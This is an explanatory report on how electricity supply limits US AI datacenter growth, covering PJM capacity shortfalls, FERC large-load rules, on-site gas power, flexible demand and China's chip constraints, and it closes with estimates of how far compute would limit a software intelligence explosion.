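Accredited supply is the planners' official count of firm capacity. PJM aims for reserves of 20% of peak demand, which should keep shortages to one day in ten years. PJM buys most of its capacity at auction, and in December 2025 it held the auction for the year starting in June 2027.

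The formula works only if all three amounts are in the same units. The 20% target refers to installed capacity, meaning the full rated output of the plants, but the auction counts accredited capacity. On average, PJM accredits 77.2% of installed capacity. It therefore converts peak demand and reserves into accredited capacity:

164,579 MW × 1.20 × 0.772 ≈ 152,400 MW.

| PJM, 2027/28 | Accredited capacity (MW) |
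|---|---|
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 |
| Held by utilities that supply themselves | 11,299 |
| Total supply | 145,777 |
| Peak demand plus required reserves | 152,400 |
| Headroom | −6,623 |

PJM also gives the shortfall as 6,517 MW. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) attributes the difference to customers who have promised to use 106.5 MW less when prices are high, which reduces the amount PJM needs. The auction left a reserve margin of 14.4% for the customers it covers, or 14.8% for the whole region. This was the first time PJM had missed its requirement since it began holding these auctions in 2007.

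Total supply in the table is lower than peak demand because the table counts accredited capacity. Those 145,777 MW correspond to about 189,000 MW of installed capacity, some 24,000 MW more than the expected peak. A shortfall means thinner reserves and a greater risk of outages in extreme conditions, though PJM expects that it may still be able to serve everyone. But PJM has no spare firm capacity for new customers, and a datacenter that draws 1,000 MW at the peak raises the requirement by another 926 MW.

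The shortfall also depends heavily on the demand forecast. It would disappear if peak demand were about 7,000 MW (4.3%) lower than PJM expects, and speculative datacenter requests could inflate the forecast by that much. PJM lowered its peak forecast slightly in January 2026 but still expects strong growth.

Higher prices could not have solved the problem in time. The auction cleared at its price cap, but capacity offered above the cap totaled at most 810 MW, about an eighth of the gap. PJM held the auction 18 months before the capacity had to be available, so a gas plant built in response to the result would have been more than two years late. New and expanded plants contributed only 774 MW, while the peak forecast rose by 5,250 MW. Low prices in earlier years may have done more harm than the cap, because investors make most decisions to build years ahead.

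The next auction, in July 2026, had almost the same result. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 6,831 MW and the reserve margin again at 14.4%.

Other regions face similar problems, though the timing is less certain. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculate that headroom across the United States will be negative by 2027. They also cite the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid and expects 13 of its 23 assessment areas to face shortfalls at some point in the next decade. That supports their forecast of a shortfall but not the 2027 date. SemiAnalysis also sells the model behind the forecast, and it notes that some developers find headroom that utilities have overlooked.

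### Why a gigawatt of solar adds less than a gigawatt of firm capacity

Planners call a power source's contribution to firm capacity its effective load carrying capability. It depends on when the grid is most likely to run short.

PJM increasingly expects shortages around dawn in winter, when people turn up their heating and the sun is barely up. A 1,000 MW solar farm that produces 20 MW at that time would add about 20 MW of firm capacity, however much electricity it generates in July.

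Solar is worth more where shortages occur on summer afternoons, but its value falls as developers build more of it, because all the farms produce at the same hours. Once they cover afternoon demand, the risk of a shortage moves to the evening, when another solar farm hardly reduces it. Texas prices show a similar effect. Between late 2020 and September 2025, the highest solar output on the ERCOT grid rose from 4 to 29.8 GW. In 2020, the price of electricity at 1 p.m. was 93% of the price in the most expensive hour, but in 2025 it was only 39%.

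Batteries can supply power after dark, but they run out. A 1,000 MW battery that lasts four hours at full output stores 4,000 megawatt-hours. It can supply 1,000 MW throughout a four-hour shortage, but only 500 MW throughout an eight-hour one. The first batteries on a grid cover the shorter shortages, so the remaining shortages are longer and the next four-hour battery is less useful.

Gas plants don't get full credit either, because extreme weather can disable many of them at once. PJM credits the gas plant it uses as a benchmark for auction prices with 77% of its rated output.

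The gap between rated and firm capacity is large nationally. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect US developers to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but they expect accredited (firm) capacity from all sources to grow by only about 15 GW a year. Datacenters will have to share that growth with new factories and other customers. Accredited capacity also depends on the planners' methods. PJM bought 3,733 MW more capacity in its July 2026 auction than in the previous one, but new and expanded plants supplied only 525 MW. Most of the increase came from higher accreditation ratings and from existing capacity that owners had not offered before.

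### Rules that could shorten the wait

Texas and the federal government are changing how large customers connect. ERCOT already lets power plants connect before the utility has finished all the upgrades, as long as they reduce their output when lines are full. Works in Progress credits this for much of ERCOT's speed in connecting plants. Batch Zero, a newer ERCOT process for large customers, includes rules for sites that combine their own generation with a grid connection. Texas also ordered a pause in August 2026.

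At the federal level, the energy secretary directed FERC in October 2025 to consider national rules for customers above 20 MW. In *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, FERC asks, among other things, whether customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is strained could get a study within 60 days. That proceeding was still open in late August 2026, but FERC has mainly taken a different approach.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for new customers of 50 MW or more. Those operators and their members serve nearly two thirds of US demand, though ERCOT is not among them. Wilson and Li (2026) explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that FERC wants studies to take 60 to 90 days and developers to commit more money as a project advances, which should deter speculative requests. Commissioner David LaCerte said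 FERC will impose its own solutions if the operators don't fix the problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

FERC has also limited what the operators can do. In October 2026 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power first to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC did allow PJM to keep a registry of large customers, which should at least improve its forecasts.

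All six operators have now filed proposals. FERC was still taking comments on December 1, 2026, when Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compared them:

| Grid operator | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| PJM | Study power plants and large customers together in 12 months; connect customers sooner if they can cut their use within five minutes |
| SPP (central US) | Keep a temporary service of up to seven years for customers that accept interruptions; make large customers pay for upgrades above a set cost |
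| MISO (Midwest and part of the South) | Standard agreements on who pays for upgrades, with financial security and a public dashboard |
| NYISO (New York) | New application procedures, with a choice of firm or interruptible service |
| CAISO (California) | Leave local utilities in charge; add a temporary flexible connection |
| ISO-NE (New England) | Require customers that want firm service to bring new power supply |

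Several of these proposals would let a datacenter connect before the utility has finished the upgrades, which could save years for a site that can tolerate interruptions. Customers that need firm power will wait longer to benefit. PJM expects to open its first 12-month study in late November 2027, so the first results would arrive in late 2028. If a project then needs a large transformer with a lead time of two to four years, it could wait until sometime between late 2030 and late 2032, unless someone orders the transformer early.

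PJM also wants to make a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 MW of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years to attract investors. FERC accepted the plan on September 29, 2026, but suspended it until February 28, 2027, while it considers who should pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The new plants would not have to be running until the year starting in June 2032, four years after the shortfall they are meant to fill.

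Economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that FERC's approach will work at all. In an article summarized in Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026), they argue that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that their institutions were not designed for customers this large or this risky. They also note that datacenter developers are already finding ways around the usual connection process, including off-grid power.

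## Can on-site power and flexible demand get round the shortage?

A company that can't get enough power from the grid can generate its own on site. It can also offer to use less in the few hours when the grid is short of power, in return for an earlier connection. If these methods work at scale, the shortage only makes AI more expensive, but otherwise it limits how much AI capacity the United States can build.

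### Is power a limit on AI or only a cost?

A datacenter needs both chips and power, so the scarcer of the two determines how much it can compute. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from a Stanford University research group, captures this in the term

min(*P*<sub>A</sub>, *P*<sub>C</sub>),

where *P*<sub>A</sub> is the available power and *P*<sub>C</sub> is, in effect, the power that the chips could use. Suppose a country has 30 GW for AI and enough chips to use 40 GW. More chips would add nothing, while another gigawatt of power would put idle chips to work. Power is then the binding limit.

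The case that power limits AI in the United States assumes that chipmakers and investors can keep up with demand. Anthropic expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count of more than 80 GW of datacenter capacity that could open by 2030. Firm capacity grows by only about 15 GW a year, and other customers need some of it. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, even if customers offer to pay more.

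In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. At the time, Epoch AI thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but was less sure about the power.

Epoch AI's essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Anson Ho and colleagues, published by December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The two positions are partly compatible, because delivering 9 GW to one site is harder than spreading it across a dozen.

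Ostrovsky makes the optimistic case. Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power. Real electricity prices have barely changed since the early 2000s, which suggests that US power companies built little new capacity because customers didn't need much more. Supply should therefore grow once demand does, and companies in a hurry can already buy gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis.

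In Epoch AI's model, a site with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build and $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including about $0.6 billion for electricity. Analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate that an on-site power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*).

| Change | Effect on the owner of a 1 GW site |
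|---|---|
| Electricity costs twice as much | $0.6 billion more a year (7% of annual cost) |
| Electricity costs four times as much | $1.8 billion more a year (21%) |
| The site needs its own power plant | $5 billion more to build (13% of capital cost) |
| The finished site stands idle for a year | $7.9 billion in costs with nothing to show for it |

On these figures, an on-site plant pays for itself if it saves about eight months of idleness. This estimate leaves out interest and assumes that fuel costs about as much as the grid power it replaces, and that the servers are already in the building. A company that expects the delay can postpone buying the servers, which make up about two thirds of the capital cost. It then loses less, but still gives up whatever it would have earned.

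Holbrook and colleagues think those lost earnings are enormous. They say a gigawatt used for inference can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to pay for the power plant in 20 days. That figure can only describe the most profitable uses, because at the same rate the world's AI datacenters would earn well over $3 trillion a year, many times what AI companies make. But the plant is worth buying even if the compute earns little more than it costs. Demand also looks strong enough for now. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

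The optimists' premise that money quickly brings more supply is the weaker one, because in the short run a high bid mostly determines who gets the next turbine. Removing the price cap in PJM's 2025 auction would have added at most 810 MW. The optimists are right about the United States as a whole only if companies can find equipment, fuel and permits outside the usual channels.

### Power plants beside the datacenter

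Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a datacenter gets from generators at or beside the site instead of through the public grid. The name refers to the meter where the site connects to the grid.

Some of these sites have no grid connection. Others run on their own generators until the utility can connect them, then keep the generators as backup, as xAI did at its first Memphis datacenter. A site can also use both on-site power and the grid permanently. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW datacenter with a 1,200 MW plant and a grid connection of only 250 MW. The utility has to supply only a quarter of the load, which may be possible years sooner. But if the whole plant fails, the datacenter has to cut its load by 750 MW or get that power elsewhere.

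Almost all the large projects burn or convert natural gas:

| Technology | Sellers include | Recent projects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | Google: 930 MW off the grid in Armstrong County | Long waits for large models; air pollution |
| Piston engines | Jenbacher, Wärtsilä, Bergen Engines, Enchanted Rock | OpenAI: more than 500 engines in Shackelford County, Texas | Hundreds of machines to install and maintain; air pollution |
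| Fuel cells | Bloom Energy | Google: 900 MW in Wyoming | Still need a gas supply |

The large gas turbines that utilities buy take three to four years to arrive. This delay has helped the makers of piston engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a truck engine burns diesel. Each engine produces 0.5 to 20 MW. A year ago, 12 manufacturers had won off-grid datacenter orders of several hundred megawatts. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22. This is good evidence for the optimists, because high prices attracted suppliers who had not been selling to datacenters.

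To supply 1.4 GW of IT power off-grid, the Shackelford campus has more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW in total. With cooling and losses, the campus will need 1.7 to 2.0 GW, which leaves between 8% and 21% of the engines as spares. Losing one engine would therefore have little effect, but losing the gas supply could stop them all.

Fuel cells convert gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they pollute the air much less. A Nebius site in New Jersey and Oracle's Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, both turned to fuel cells after permitting delays. But Project Jupiter still needs a gas pipeline, which is also late.

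Solar panels with batteries need neither fuel nor an air permit, but it is hard to run a datacenter on them alone. Suppose a solar farm produces a quarter of its rated output on average and a winter night lasts 14 hours. A site with a constant load of 1 GW would then need at least 4 GW of panels and 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, more than three times the capacity of a four-hour, 1 GW battery. The site would still run short of power after a few cloudy days. Most companies will therefore use solar to save gas and batteries to cover short gaps in supply.

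Off-grid sites are usually less reliable than those on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects designed for 99% or 99.9% availability off the grid, which is expected to rise to 99.9% or 99.99% once they connect. Many AI companies now accept the lower reliability, which makes on-site power cheaper because they need fewer spare generators.

### Permits, gas and money

An on-site plant avoids the wait for a grid connection but faces other waits, such as for an air permit. US air permits depend on a plant's potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would produce if it ran at full output all year. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of one pollutant usually needs a full federal-style review, with air-quality modeling and public comment. The law requires a decision within a year of a complete application, but there are no national figures on how long these reviews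 take. SemiAnalysis says a permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, but Texas approved the Abilene plant in six days.

Differences like this make the choice of state important. Mississippi, where xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, let the company run turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit because the state classed them as temporary. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court, and a January 2026 federal rule confirmed that emission standards apply to all but the smallest turbines. The lawsuit and the rule could make the exemption harder for other companies to use.

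Financing can also be a problem, even though the power plant is cheap compared with the chips. A developer once needed a few million dollars to apply for a grid connection and hold its place in the queue, whereas an off-grid site needs billions before it earns anything. Lenders want a signed customer, the customer wants a credible opening date, and the developer can't give one until it has paid deposits on the equipment. Large companies can pay for the plant themselves. Smaller developers increasingly turn to firms such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators and sell the power under long contracts. These firms can also truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready.

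### From orders to working plants

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter equipment to power AI, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. The total may include equipment for use outside the US. They expect on-site power to run only about 3 GW of US IT capacity by the end of 2026.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues ask in the title of their June 2026 analysis whether the United States is heading for 40 GW or more of on-site power by 2028. If on-site power doubled each year from 3 GW, it would reach 12 GW by the end of 2028, or 27 GW if it tripled each year. To reach 40 GW, it would have to grow more than 3.6-fold in each of the two years.

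The order book is large enough in principle. Shackelford needs about 1.5 GW of engines for each gigawatt of IT power. At that ratio, 40 GW of IT power would take about 61 GW of equipment, or 81% of all orders. Companies would have to install nearly all of that equipment in the United States within two years, with permits and gas supplies.

The record of ordinary power plants gives little reason to expect on-site power to get round the shortage. Developers in PJM abandoned 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements. Permitting caused 29% of the changes to PJM project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains caused 23%. An on-site plant can avoid the grid operator, but it still faces both problems. Some buyers are already reselling turbines they ordered for datacenters that failed.

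Unlike most projects in PJM, on-site projects have a customer who loses a great deal of money if the plant is late. Their completion rate should be higher, but 12 to 27 GW by the end of 2028 looks more likely than 40 GW. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind its counts and forecasts, so outsiders can't easily check them.

### Using less when the grid is short

Utilities build the grid for the hours of highest demand, such as the hottest afternoon of a Texas summer. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. A datacenter that cuts its power use during the peak can run on that capacity the rest of the time.

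In PJM, a 1,000 MW datacenter that reliably dropped to 400 MW at the peak would raise the capacity requirement by about 370 MW, compared with 926 MW if it didn't reduce its demand. If it could switch off completely at the peak, it would add nothing to the requirement.

The best-known estimates come from Duke University. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Duke researchers concluded that roughly 100 GW of new load could connect in the near term without new power plants or grid upgrades. Ostrovsky puts the figure at 76 GW if datacenters cut their annual energy use by 0.25%. The figures probably differ because they are based on different assumptions about how much datacenters would cut. Either amount would cover several years of growth.

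A 0.25% cut equals 22 hours a year with the site switched off, or 88 hours at three quarters of full power. For the 1 GW site above, 22 idle hours would waste about $20 million of fixed costs, compared with $7.9 billion for a year without power. If the cuts stayed that small, flexibility would be much cheaper than building a power plant.

A datacenter can reduce its draw from the grid by using batteries or standby generators, slowing its chips, or moving work elsewhere. Inference is the easiest work to move. The US energy secretary's advisory board has said that operators could send some requests to regions with spare grid power, with little effect on users, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. Training is harder to move because it needs high, steady power. Operators could pause a training run, but all its chips would sit idle.

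The national estimates are also too optimistic for many individual sites. Spare power in one region can't help a datacenter behind a full transmission line in another. The hours of shortage may fall together in one cold spell, when four-hour batteries run out and generators approach their pollution limits. As more flexible datacenters connect, they use up the spare power, so each has to cut its demand more often. The advisory board concluded that flexibility can ease stress on the grid but can't replace firm power.

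Until recently, datacenters also had little reason to offer flexibility. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that markets can pay power producers to reduce output when there is too much electricity, but that no framework rewarded large customers for using less when there was too little. Utilities planned as though every customer would draw its maximum at once, so a flexible datacenter could wait as long for a connection as an inflexible one. PJM's proposal would change that by connecting customers sooner if they can cut their use within five minutes.

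Texas already has working rules for datacenters that take power from an existing plant next door, and by May 2026 it had approved two such arrangements. One pairs a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County with a 760 MW datacenter. If ERCOT orders it to, the datacenter must cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes so that the plant can send its full output to the grid.

### The comparison with China

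Power is not the main limit on AI everywhere. In China, AI companies have little trouble getting electricity. Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology who toured the country's AI centers in 2025, found that people there treated power as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). Yet China has none of the world's largest AI datacenters, because US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

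Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put that computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has since grown, so the share is now closer to 5%.

| Site | IT power | Capacity in H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
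| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | about 840 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | about 1.5 million | about 1,200 |

Horinger has about a seventh of Colossus 2's power but only about a twentieth of its computing capacity, because Horinger's chips do less work per watt. Power supply doesn't seem to be limiting Horinger's computing capacity. Its substation can supply 304 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which is more than the current buildings need, even with cooling.

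Easy access to power hasn't made Horinger quick to build either. It took 20 months from land clearing to the first operating building and 34 months to reach 170 MW, whereas Colossus 2 opened after eight months. A chip shortage may explain part of the delay, but one building also waited for cooling towers.

China has plenty of energy, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that this lets it make up for weaker chips by using several times as many. At Horinger's efficiency, matching Colossus 2 would take about 3.1 GW of IT power, which is a lot but perhaps not beyond a country that builds power plants quickly. It would also take about 2.1 million Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates that Huawei makes 300,000 to 600,000 of its 910C chips, the main type used at Horinger, each year. Matching this one American site would therefore use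 three and a half to seven years of that output.

A planned DeepSeek datacenter in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has a similar mismatch. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site would have roughly 1 GW and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building implies that each of these chips needs about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power, so 160,000 would use less than 300 MW. DeepSeek may order more later, but it seems to have found power for the site before finding enough chips to use it.

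China's total compute is hard to measure. ChinaTalk estimated 2.5 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on chips designed in the United States. China can get round its shortage to some extent, mostly through imports, smuggling and foreign cloud services.

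### Which limit binds, where and until when?

In the United States, power is now the tighter limit for many large new sites, and probably will be until at least 2028. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues don't expect additions of gas plants to the grid to pick up before then, and most on-site projects aim to start in 2027 or 2028. The limit is much tighter in Northern Virginia than in Texas, where gas is nearby and permits come quickly. It is also tighter for a developer that can't raise $5 billion than for Google or OpenAI.

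So far, though, the power shortage has delayed US growth more than it has capped it. The record for IT power at a single site still doubles every ten months. The optimists are right that companies will pay to get power sooner and that new suppliers respond, but the response takes years.

Whether power still limits datacenter growth after 2028 depends on how many on-site plants companies finish. SemiAnalysis expects annual additions of US datacenter capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, while the grid adds a little over 20 GW of firm capacity a year. Even if datacenters got all of that, on-site plants and flexible demand would have to cover more than 60 GW of the additions in 2030. If they fall far short, power will still limit growth that year.

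If on-site power and flexible demand get round the power shortage, chips could become the tighter limit in the United States too. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects US power supply to keep growing while the industry runs short of advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him. His own firm's figures for the grid make this less certain than he suggests.

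In China, chips will probably be the main limit on AI computing for the rest of the decade. High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main constraint today. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give it about 100 times as much computing power. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking their circuits in layers, but the first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

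A change in US policy could shorten that period. Since January 2026, the US government has been willing to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. CFR calculates that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. With enough of these chips, China could use its easier access to power to build much larger datacenters.

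## How long would these limits bind if AI capabilities rose quickly?

A sudden rise in AI capabilities would immediately make compute more valuable, but companies could do little to increase the supply over the following year or two. Most of the capacity added in that time would come from sites they had already started. Whether capabilities could keep rising in the meantime would depend on how much more developers could get out of their existing hardware.

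### Why money adds nothing at first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 2 GW of IT power running and another 3 GW under construction, all due within two years. A new site takes two years from order to operation. The developer's newest model then turns out to be far more capable than anyone expected, so the developer orders another 10 GW. For the next two years, its capacity can still rise only from 2 GW to 5 GW, however much it orders.

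In general, until the lead time of the new orders has passed,

capacity = what is running at the start + earlier orders that have opened since.

Spending doesn't appear in the formula. The 5 GW is also a best case, because construction often slips by months.

The developer could rent capacity from a rival, but that only moves compute from one company to another. It could also look for an empty factory and temporary generators, as xAI did for Colossus. If this took eight months, the developer would have some extra capacity within the first year, limited by the buildings and generators it could find.

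The industry is in much the same position, because most of the sites that will set records through early 2028 are already under construction.

### Getting more from the same power

Better algorithms can raise capability without new hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, measured by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. A common figure is threefold a year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and one estimate for the whole development process is tenfold. At threefold a year, the developer's compute would go nine times as far after two years, while the planned sites would increase the amount of compute by a factor of only 2.5.

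Those rates may not hold on fixed hardware, however, because researchers measured them while compute was growing quickly. Some algorithms only pay off in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

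where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute.

Newer chips can also raise output without more power. Computing capacity per watt at the record sites grows by roughly 40% a year, so chips that are two years newer do about twice as much work per watt. They also arrive much sooner than a grid connection. But refitting 2 GW would cost about $52 billion at Epoch AI's current prices, and the site would lose output during the work. An older building might also need new cooling equipment. Refitting also uses chips that could have gone into a new site, so it makes sense where power is scarcer than chips, as in much of the United States, but makes less sense in China.

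The quickest step is to move compute from serving customers to research. OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two in 2025, so a similar company could at most double its research compute this way, and would lose its revenue from customers. The company could also pause experiments to free compute for one very large training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Some reallocation is already happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

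For the invented developer, the most optimistic case looks like this:

| Change over two years | Effect on research compute |
|---|---|
| Planned sites open | × 2.5 |
| Every chip does twice as much work per watt | × 2 |
| All customer compute moves to research | × 2 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | × 9 |
| All of these together | × 90 |

Hardware and reallocation supply a factor of ten, and algorithms supply the rest. The developer can move its customers' compute only once, but algorithms can keep improving. The ninefold gain assumes that research continues at its usual pace. If AI systems made research much faster, better algorithms could matter far more than any hardware the developer builds.

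### Can AI researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and it needs compute to test the ideas. As AI systems take over the thinking, a developer could have the equivalent of millions of researchers but only the compute in its datacenters. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without additional hardware. Whether one is possible depends partly on how many experiments better thinking can replace.

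Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers to a fixed amount of compute eventually stops helping. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers.

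Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, calculates how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited researchers and today's compute. If the two inputs start with equal weight and σ is below 1, the maximum speedup is

2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
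| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Small differences in σ have a huge effect on the maximum when σ is near 1, as it may well be for AI research. The maximum also depends on the weights. With σ at about 0.7, a typical estimate for US manufacturing, the maximum is roughly six times, but it falls to less than three if compute has two thirds of the weight.

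Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more compute per employee, and from this Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range where compute and staff are substitutes.

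They then repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew so quickly. The estimate was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

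Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculate compute prices differently.

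Forethought argues that compute will limit AI research less than the manufacturing figures suggest. Those figures describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems that do research could also become smarter and faster. In a survey it cites, the median guess of eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. There are also ways to improve AI that need few large experiments, such as building better tools around an existing model, and only one of them has to work.

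If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Forethought argues that progress does not depend only on experiments near the size of the largest models. It points out that the world can run far fewer of those than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, yet progress has not slowed. If this is correct, Whitfill and Wu are wrong to assume that progress requires a constant number of large experiments. It would not prove that research could do without new hardware, because total compute grew throughout those ten years.

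Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a serious limit only late in a software intelligence explosion. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, and with algorithms improving threefold a year, a 100,000-fold rise would normally take a little over four years.

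Even with no hard ceiling, limited compute could stop the acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the case where σ is 1 and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort. Extra AI researchers then contribute only a third as much as they would if research needed no compute, which cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Each improvement then yields less progress than the next one requires, and the acceleration dies out.

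### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ. They ask how much more research a developer gets done when its AI becomes slightly more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Progress accelerates by itself, with compute and staff held constant, if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1.

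The paper sets the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, based on how index scores rise with training compute. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each additional index point.

The economists estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI benefited its engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup> per point, or about 9%. The economists think the staff overestimated their gain, so the true figure is probably lower.

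But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that progress was not accelerating by itself over the period as a whole, but weak evidence about next year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly for an intelligence explosion. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much compute for each, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. If AI needs less compute but still can't do certain tasks, research can move only as fast as humans do those tasks.

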